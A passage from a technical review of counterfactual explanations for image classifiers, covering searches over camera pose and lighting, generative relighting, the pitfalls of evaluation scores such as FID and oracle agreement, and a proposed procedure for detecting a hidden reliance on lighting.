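2. It renders each one and records how confident the classifier is in the correct label.
3. It moves and reshapes the region it draws from towards the lists with the lowest confidence.
4. It repeats this up to 15 times and stops at the first error.

For a ResNet18, changing the camera caused errors on 71% of correctly labelled images, at an average distance of 1.83% of the parameters' range. Changing the lights caused errors on 42%, at an average distance of 6.52%. The network had labelled only about three quarters of new renders correctly, so many images were probably already close to a decision boundary.

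### Turning an error search into an explanation

An error search keeps a result only if the new label is wrong. Someone who wants explanations from these methods has to drop that condition, since a counterfactual's new label may be correct, and add several things:

1. **The image to be explained.** The search has to start from parameters whose render matches the user's photograph. If the classifier labels the render differently from the photograph, the result explains another image.
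2. **A target class.** Alcorn and colleagues tried this with the 50 most common wrong labels for each object. They estimated the gradient by nudging each parameter up and down and comparing the two renders. This reached the target in a median of 92% of runs, against 78% for random search.
3. **A closeness term.** Alcorn and colleagues only maximised the probability of the target, and CMA-Search stops at the first error it meets. Neither looks for the nearest one.
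4. **The change in parameters.** A user learns more from "the camera is 12 degrees lower and the light is the same" than from two pictures alone.

Even when the search is over lighting and pose, the nearest answer may be a camera movement too small to see. The result is still an adversarial example, found by changing the scene settings instead of the pixels. It shows that the label is unstable at this viewpoint, but not what the classifier relies on. One remedy is to require the new label to hold over a range of nearby settings. Liu, Tao and colleagues did something similar when they optimised one light for five camera views at once. That light caused errors in 64.2% of views that the search had not used.

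In *COGENT*, Rząsa, Zabdyr and colleagues (2026) built a counterfactual explanation in scene parameters for Sybil, a network that predicts lung cancer risk from a CT scan. They represent the scan as a collection of soft 3D blobs, each with a position, size, orientation, opacity and brightness. The search changes these numbers until Sybil's risk score approaches a chosen value, keeping each number within ε of its starting value. A radiologist judged that the edits reduced signs of disease in 40% of cases, made no difference in 40% and made them worse in 20%.

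COGENT's changes overlapped with the tumour far more than the areas highlighted by five older explanation methods did. But the search only changes blobs inside a tumour outline supplied in advance, which largely explains the overlap, so the overlap can't show that Sybil relies on the tumour. The edits are also local, and the experiment doesn't show how well the approach would work for lighting or pose.

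### Degrees against units of light

Measuring distance across both lighting and pose requires deciding how many degrees of rotation count as much as a given change of light. Jain and colleagues note in a footnote that scene parameters are "not homogeneous" and that one function may not give a suitable distance for all of them. Madan and colleagues divided each distance by the range of the parameters, but the result then depends on how wide a range the experimenter chose.

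Suppose two edits flip the label equally well: rolling the camera by five degrees, and cutting the light by 20%. Three reasonable scales give these distances:

| One unit of distance | Roll by 5° | Cut the light by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The full range (360° or all the light) | 0.014 | 0.20 |
| The usual variation at a fixed street camera (say 1° or 40%) | 5 | 0.5 |
| The smallest change people notice (3.6° or 4.9 grey levels) | 1.4 | 2.5 |

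The last entry is for a mid-grey area, which darkens by about 12 levels. The search returns the roll under the first and third scales, and the darkening under the second. The second scale is the most useful for an audit of that street camera, because it favours changes that will often occur in the camera's images. An engineer deciding where else to install the classifier may want a different scale.

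No scale for comparing changes in camera angle with changes in lighting is neutral, so it is safer to search each separately. One search reports the smallest change in angle that flips the prediction with the lighting fixed, and the other reports the smallest change in lighting that does so with the camera fixed. These searches miss flips that need both changes, which a joint search can look for afterwards. Distances between angles must also account for wraparound, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are only 2 degrees apart. Alcorn and colleagues handled this by storing each angle as its cosine and sine.

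When the search runs over lighting and pose directly, readers can at least inspect how much a change in one counts relative to a change in the other. A pixel-wise distance also weights the two against each other, but nobody chose that weighting, and it depends on the texture of the image.

### Photographs without a 3D model

Few people who want to explain a photograph have a 3D model of what it shows. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 models and kept the 30 best after checking how well the network recognised them and comparing renders with photographs. Renderers also simplify light. Liu, Tao and colleagues' renderer assumes matte surfaces, distant lights and no light bouncing between objects, so a search with it can't reveal that a classifier relies on glossy highlights.

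Generative models can now replace the renderer. In an early attempt in 2021, Madan and colleagues used a model that generates new views to move the camera slightly in ImageNet photographs. The model couldn't change the lighting, and they discarded its blurry results.

Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, turned the objects themselves. Their program cuts the object out of a single photograph and fills in the background. It then builds a 3D version of the object, changes its angle, position or size, and blends it back in. A gradient-free search looks for the pose that is worst for the classifier. They tested OpenCLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. On 300 ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of one version fell from 98.0% to 62.6% in random poses and to 18.0% in the worst ones found.

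To check that pose was the cause, Ruan and colleagues photographed 12 everyday objects, ran the search, and then filmed the real objects in the poses it had found. OpenCLIP correctly labelled all the original photographs, none of the generated images, and 51.3% of the filmed frames. Pose therefore causes many real errors, but the generated images exaggerate how many. Ruan and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the data and in camera settings. Generator artefacts are another likely cause, since GPT-4o rated the realism of such images at only about 2.5 out of 5, even when the search rewarded natural-looking results.

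Two later studies relit photographs with the diffusion model IC-Light. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) represented the lighting as several point lights, each with a position, an intensity and a radius. They searched for lighting that lowers the probability that CLIP, a model of the same type as OpenCLIP, assigns to the correct label. The lighting they found also misled larger models that answer questions about images. But their closeness term is LPIPS between the original and relit pictures, so it still penalises new lighting for how much it changes the picture. Comparing the lists of lights instead would make this a search in scene parameters.

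*Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models that caption images and answer questions about them. ChatGPT suggests a light's direction and initial colours, and the search first adjusts those colours. The search then alters individual pixels in the small picture that represents the light for IC-Light. This second stage strengthens the attack but suits explanations poorly, because a short phrase like "warm light from the left" may no longer describe the result.

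Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. *PIXLRelight* (2026) applies physically specified lighting to ordinary photographs in under a tenth of a second per image, so the relighting in a search over 300 settings would take less than 30 seconds.

The accuracy of lighting edits is harder to judge. *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (2026) compares generative models' edits with about 1,000 pairs of photographs of indoor scenes, taken with a light physically switched on and off. The best models came close to the real change but did not fully match it. *Shedding Light* (2026) tests whether 16 models can light new objects consistently when inserting them into real photographs.

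The usual similarity scores do little to help detect mistakes in images of new viewpoints. *Appreciate the View* (2025) compares correct and incorrect views of the same objects. The average LPIPS distance was 0.163 for correct views and 0.178 for incorrect ones, and a score based on squared pixel error was slightly better for the incorrect views. A simple classifier trained on a diffusion model's internal features separated the two much better and ranked a correct view above an incorrect one about 90% of the time.

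As with an autoencoder, a user should first run the photograph through the whole process with the light and pose unchanged. If the label still flips, the generator caused the flip.

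## Checking what the closeness term has hidden

Engineers usually judge counterfactuals by a set of scores, and many of those scores measure closeness to the original, which the distance penalty already favors. In the street scene, the dusk edit and the lamp edit change the label equally well, but the lamp edit has smaller L1, L2 and SSIM distances. A search that returns the lamp edit therefore scores better on all three, even if the classifier relies mostly on brightness.

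### What common scores reward

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, tested the scores used to evaluate counterfactuals. They made counterfactuals with an L1-penalised gradient search like that of Wachter and colleagues, a gradient search that also pulls the image towards a typical member of the target class, and a generative network that also serves as the classifier. People would struggle to recognise the target class in most pictures from the two gradient searches, but the generative network's pictures show it clearly.

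| Method | Digits: L1 + L2 | Digits: FID | Digits: second classifier agrees | Faces: L1 + L2 | Faces: FID | Faces: second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 search | 16 | 25 | 48% | 147 | 206 | 83% |
| Search with typical examples | 43 | 174 | 39% | 344 | 484 | 33% |
| Generative network | 99 | 38 | 92% | 684 | 98 | 90% |

The L1 search has the smallest pixel distance on both digits and faces. On digits it also has the best FID, although a second classifier labels fewer than half of its pictures as the target digit. On faces, the generative network has the best FID. In one example, where a 7 should become a 9, a picture that still looks like a 7 is about a tenth as far from the original as a convincing 9.

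The agreement columns show what Hvilshøj and colleagues call the oracle score, which is how often a second, separately trained classifier gives the counterfactual the same label as the classifier under study. Faint adversarial changes tend to work only on the network they were computed for, so this score should expose them, but how well it does so depends on the second classifier. When Hvilshøj and colleagues retrained the second classifier with pixel values rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5, its agreement on the same digits from the L1 search rose from 48% to 73%. Its agreement on digits from the generative network rose only from 92% to 93%.

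The oracle score poses a worse problem for an auditor. Suppose the classifier under study labels any dark street "night", and the second classifier has learned to ignore brightness. A counterfactual that darkens the street exposes this fault but flips only the first classifier, so it counts as a failure. In 2025, Bender and colleagues instead trained a second network, from a new random start, to imitate the first one's outputs. Such a copy should also rely on brightness, but it should not share weaknesses specific to the first network's weights.

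Hvilshøj and colleagues also proposed a label variation score, which uses a separate classifier for each label in the data set and measures how much each classifier's output changes between the original and the counterfactual. They tested it on digits with random labels, where only ten pixels in the top left corner indicated the label. The generative network changed only the corner, but the score showed that both gradient searches had also altered the digit. With a label for lighting, an auditor could use the score to check whether counterfactuals change the light. But it covers only labelled attributes, and the 40 in CelebA, the usual set of face photographs, don't include the direction of the light.

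Similarity scores based on neural networks are also higher for small edits. Jeanneret and colleagues compared originals and counterfactuals using the features of a face-recognition network. For smiles, the raw output of their method ACE scored 0.92, the finished picture 0.89 and DiME 0.67. Yet they had added the finishing stage to undo needless changes in the raw output, such as a different hairstyle. A similarity score that also works on subjects other than faces gave the same order. They took this agreement as a sign that the more general score works, but it also means that both scores rank the raw output above the finished pictures.

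### Splitting the data before computing FID

Jeanneret and colleagues explain that FID scores are too favorable for small edits because most pixels of a counterfactual are untouched, and these dominate the comparison with the originals. They therefore split the data into two halves, make counterfactuals for one half and compare them with the originals in the other. They repeat this ten times and average the results.

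Using split FID instead of FID can change how methods rank. For age on the larger face photographs, ACE with L2 had a better FID than DiME (16.4 against 18.7) but a slightly worse split FID (28.2 against 27.8). Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose own method is CECAS, report a larger reversal for smiles in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*.

| Method | FID | Split FID |
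|---|---|---|
| DiME | 12.3 | 25.5 |
| ACE | 4.2 | 26.4 |
| CECAS | 3.8 | 25.7 |

DiME moves from last place to first, although differences of less than one point are too small to rank three methods. (FID values from different papers can't be mixed. DiME has 3.17 for smiles in Jeanneret and colleagues' paper, on the same data set.)

Splitting the data set doesn't remove the bias against lighting changes. Two random halves have similar statistics, so unedited photographs still get close to the best possible score. If all the originals are daylight scenes, dusk counterfactuals will differ from the other half in much the same way as from their own originals. A comparison with real photographs of the target class, such as night scenes, would be fairer, since many of those are dark.

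### When the score and the search share an opinion

CECAS deliberately tries to hold some image features fixed. Qiao and colleagues separate the classifier's internal features into those that cause the label and those that merely accompany it, which they call spurious. They train a small auxiliary classifier to predict the label from the spurious features, and penalise any edit that changes its prediction. They acknowledge that "the explained model may rely on such factors", but argue that changing them rarely gives a useful explanation.

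This removes evidence that someone looking for the classifier's faults would need. When ACE turned young women into old ones, it sometimes put dark patches on their chins. Qiao and colleagues attribute the patches to the link between beards and age among the men in the data, and they consider CECAS better for leaving them out. But if the classifier has learned that beards mean age, the patches are crude evidence of a real fault. When Qiao and colleagues raised the weight of their penalty, the flip rate fell. That would happen if some labels could change only through the spurious features, but a heavier penalty of any kind can also lower the flip rate.

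As part of their evaluation, GPT-4o marked the counterfactuals for validity, sparsity, proximity and realism. The sparsity mark depends partly on whether the changed regions are causally relevant, so a counterfactual that correctly exposed a reliance on lighting would lose marks. CECAS came first on seven of the eight data sets, but it was built to avoid the changes that this mark penalises. PCG's fivefold lead raised a similar doubt, because it appeared only when a robust network measured the distance.

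### Averages that leave out the failures

A method can also look good because the averages include only its successes. In *Does Target Class Matter?* (2026), Kareem, Bosman and colleagues ran five methods on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with nine networks, 100 images and every possible target class. PIECE, a method that uses a generator to replace features that are unusual for the target class, reached only 27% of the targets on MNIST within the time limit, although it reached at least one target for 79% of the images. It turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%.

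PIECE also had some of the best plausibility scores, but Kareem and colleagues computed these only on counterfactuals that reached their target. PIECE's average therefore covers only the easiest quarter of the task. The same filter could hide a problem with lighting. If a budget rules out every edit that darkens the scene, images that need such an edit count as failed searches and drop out of the average, and the remaining scores may look excellent.

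Different plausibility scores are barely correlated. Across 22,877 digit counterfactuals, the correlation between a score based on autoencoders and one based on similarity to real images of the target class was 0.014, and on the photographs it was −0.066.

Kareem and colleagues add Moran's I, a statistic from geography that measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar values. It is near 1 for smooth areas, near 0 for random noise and −1 for a perfect checkerboard. On digits, the L1 search changed Moran's I least, by 0.06 on average. Kareem and colleagues suspect this is because its pictures stay close to the originals, not because they are more plausible. The pictures' average L2 distance from the originals was 5.4, against 15 to 24 for the other methods. But on CIFAR-10, the L1 search ended up about twice as far from the originals as the three methods with generators, so an L1 penalty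 does not guarantee a small distance.

Unlike the distances, Moran's I doesn't change when an edit darkens a whole picture evenly, because its formula uses only differences from the picture's average value and divides out their overall size. It can help an auditor discard checkerboard artefacts without discarding edits that change a scene to dusk. But it doesn't measure whether an edit is meaningful, and very faint noise barely affects it.

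### Counting success only below a threshold

In their study of medical images, Kelly and colleagues count a counterfactual as successful only if it changes the label and its distance from the original is below a threshold t. They plotted the success rate against t for L1, L2, SSIM and LPIPS, using 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. The largest t was the 99th percentile of the distances between pairs of images in the data set.

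They compared their rectangle search with pasting in pixels from a diseased image, with a GAN (a generator trained against a second network that is trained to detect its fakes) and with a diffusion model. On the brain scans, the best version of their search reached a success rate of 85% at a threshold of 0.25 in LPIPS and at 0.2 in 1 − SSIM, and it led at strict thresholds under both measures. The choice of distance mattered more for the GAN, which changed the label of most brain scans but had a success rate of zero under L1 and L2 at every threshold tested. Its images were further from their originals than nearly all pairs of different scans are from each other. A shift in overall brightness could contribute to such a gap, because L1 and L2 penalise brightness shifts heavily.

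On the skin photographs, the ranking depended on the threshold. The rectangle search led at strict thresholds, with 67% at 0.48 in LPIPS and 0.21 in 1 − SSIM, but the GAN, the diffusion model and one of the pasting methods overtook it at looser ones. Kelly and colleagues discount this because the other methods change much more of the picture, which is reasonable if a doctor wants to see a small, specific change. But the result is partly due to the design, because their search stops at an L2 limit and edits only inside a rectangle, while the GAN and the diffusion model have neither restriction.

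Agreement between the four distances is also weaker support than it seems, because all of them add up or average differences over positions in the picture. In the street scene, 1 − SSIM is about 0.01 for the lamp and 0.035 for dusk, so a threshold of 0.02 accepts only the lamp, while a threshold of 0.04 accepts both. If a scan classifier relied on the scanner's brightness setting, the counterfactual that exposed this would change the entire scan, and a strict threshold would count it as a failure.

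Kelly and colleagues also measured how far the counterfactuals were from one another. The GAN's images were much more alike than the originals, so it had probably learned to turn every patient into nearly the same picture. This check is useful because a flip rate would never reveal that problem, but a method that changes almost nothing passes easily, since its images stay about as varied as the originals.

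### Sparse in factors rather than pixels

Bender and colleagues argued in 2025 that a counterfactual should change few meaningful factors, even if the distance is not the smallest possible. They measure this with a list of factors, such as the 40 face attributes. If Δ holds the change in each factor, their sparsity score is

1 − (average of |Δ| over the other factors) / (largest |Δ|)

A change in one factor alone scores 1, and an equal change in all of them scores 0. If a street scene has factors for sunlight, lamps, cars and camera angle, dusk and a change to a lamp both score 1, because each changes only one factor. This measure is much better for lighting than pixel distance, provided the factors include lighting.

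Their method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), also addresses a weakness of generative searches. Even among realistic images, a classifier's output can have small local irregularities, and a search for the nearest flip will exploit them. SCE works as follows:

1. It trains a copy of the classifier whose output changes more smoothly. The training uses adversarial images, blends of two images and softened labels.
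2. It searches through a diffusion filter, as ACE does, but follows the copy's gradient instead of the real classifier's.
3. After each step, it restores the original wherever the picture has changed little. An L1 penalty also holds the picture near the original.
4. It stops when the real classifier changes its answer.
5. It then looks for another counterfactual, but blocks the changes it has already used. If the first one removed a bow tie, the second has to change something else, such as a hat.

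Bender and colleagues built a data set called Square to test whether the L1 penalty and this mask hide large changes. Each picture shows a small square on a plain background, and four numbers describe it completely: the square's brightness, its two coordinates and the background's brightness. The correct label depends on the square's brightness. In the training data, the background's brightness also nearly always matches the label, so the classifier learns to use the background.

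The table shows how often each method flipped the label and how often its counterfactuals changed the background, as a percentage of how often the background really dominated. "Gain" is the percentage of the classifier's errors that disappeared after retraining with the counterfactuals. FastDiME is a faster version of DiME. The last column is averaged over four runs and comes from a 2026 comparison by Bender and colleagues.

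| Method | Flip rate | Background changes | Gain, 2025 | Gain, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 36.7% | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 69.1% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 7.4% | −3.3% | 66.3% |
| SCE | 100.0% | 103.9% | 93.4% | 90.6% |

SCE's lead over the best of the three older methods shrank from 84.1 points in the 2025 paper to 21.5 in the 2026 paper, so the 2025 gains make the older methods look worse than they are. The standard deviation of ACE's 2026 gain across runs was also as large as the average gain.

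SCE's result is evidence that L1 doesn't always hide large changes. A brighter background alters most of the picture, much as brighter light would, and SCE showed it reliably. When Bender and colleagues removed both the L1 penalty and the mask, the score for background changes fell from 103.9% to 25.8%, and the gain fell from 93.4% to 68.7%. The two restrictions helped the search here, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

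Square suits a mask unusually well because the square and the background occupy different pixels, so the program can restore one and leave the other changed. On a face, lighting affects the same pixels as the mouth, so restoring the original lighting would also restore the original mouth. Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that SCE's ways of keeping edits sparse and varied fail when factors overlap, for example because one is global. On a hair-colour classifier that had also learned to use gender, SCE's gain was 23.4%, compared with 35.5% for their newer method, DiDAE.

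DiDAE has no pixel penalty. It encodes an image as features from a large pretrained network, shifts those features along one direction, and generates the edited image with a diffusion model. A separate noise code preserves whatever the features don't capture, which Bender and colleagues say can include pose and layout. The method may therefore be able to change the lighting and still hide a classifier's reliance on viewpoint.

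The researchers now look at the gain first. An adversarial pattern that works on several networks can inflate scores based on a second network, and they found that some of SCE's high scores came from adding masks and textures to faces. The classifier learns nothing from a meaningless pattern during retraining, so the pattern brings no gain. But the gain depends on test images in which the suspected cue no longer goes together with the label. If nobody suspected lighting when collecting the test images, a classifier could keep relying on lighting and still show a large gain.

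### Four checks for a hidden lighting cue

A classifier may still rely on lighting even if none of the counterfactuals shows a change of lighting. How strongly their absence counts against this depends on how often the explainer would show such a change if the classifier did rely on lighting. Suppose an engineer initially puts the chance that it does at 50%, and assumes the explainer never shows a lighting change by mistake. Finding no such change lowers the estimate to 47% if the explainer would reveal a real reliance only 10% of the time, but to about 5% if it would do so 95% of the time.

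The following procedure is a proposal. Parts of it adapt published experiments, but nobody has tested the four checks together.

**1. Increase the budget and watch the kind of change.** As the budget grows, an engineer can track a number that separates darkening from noise and local edits. For a change δ to n pixel values, it is

(Σᵢ δᵢ)² / (n · Σᵢ δᵢ²)

This number is 1 when every value changes by the same amount, 0.003 for the lamp, and close to 0 for noise whose increases and decreases cancel. If it jumps as the budget grows, the smaller budget was excluding a change in brightness. If it stays low, the smaller budget may still have been excluding one, because a larger budget also permits stronger local edits. The number does not detect a change in the direction of the light, so someone still has to look at the pictures.

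**2. A second search can use a distance that ranks known edits differently.** Before running it, an investigator can compute both distances for a darkened copy and a locally edited copy of a few photographs. If the local edit is closer to the original under both distances, the second search will probably repeat the bias of the first. A distance that accounts for correlations between pixels, or one measured in scene parameters, is more likely than SSIM to reverse the order. The investigator can then adjust the weights until the flip rates match, keeping the mask and noise level fixed. If one search then returns lamps and the other returns dusk, the classifier responds to both, and the choice of distance determined which one the user saw.

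**3. Changing the light, colour and angle directly** needs no search or closeness term. Multiplying the stored values by 0.73 halves the light, and the picture can also be tinted towards orange or blue and rotated by a few degrees. Cropping the rotated and unrotated pictures in the same way keeps blank corners from affecting the result. The test should record the classifier's score as well as its label, because a change that moves the score halfway to the threshold can flip the label when combined with another change. For the same reason, the test should include the counterfactuals as well as the originals.

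Suppose darkening changes the classifier's decision on 150 of 1,000 street scenes, but none of their counterfactuals is darker. The search has then missed a cue that the classifier uses, and the first things to check are the closeness term, the mask and the generator. If darkening barely changes any score, that is much better evidence that the classifier ignores brightness than a lack of darker counterfactuals, however many were generated. The test covers only the range of darkening tried, and darkening an image evenly does not imitate moving shadows. Testing those requires a relighting model or new photographs.

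**4. Plant a lighting cue and see whether the explainer shows it.** Train a copy of the classifier on data in which lighting predicts the label, for instance by darkening 98% of the freight cars and only 2% of the passenger cars. (Bender and colleagues used 98% for the cues in two of their data sets.) Use the third check to confirm that the copy relies on darkness. Then run the explainer on it with the same settings as for the original classifier, and count how many counterfactuals change the light. Repeat the count on a second copy trained without the cue to measure how often the explainer changes the light anyway.

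Bender and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2026 with a local cue. They selected training images of fireboats and lifeboats so that a jet of water indicated the label, and DiDAE ranked the jet first in a dictionary of 6,144 directions. The test also showed why predicted flips need checking. A simplified copy of the classifier predicted 444 flips for the jet. When DiDAE generated the images, both the real classifier's answer and the intended feature changed in 92 cases. For another direction, both changed in only 4 of the 309 predicted flips.

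If the explainer misses the planted darkness, the absence of lighting changes in the original explanations is not evidence that the classifier ignores lighting. If it shows the darkness, the next step is to repeat the test with a weaker cue, such as darkening 80% and then 60% of the freight cars. Planted cues are usually cleaner than those in real photographs, so the explainer's success rate on them probably overstates how often it would find real ones.
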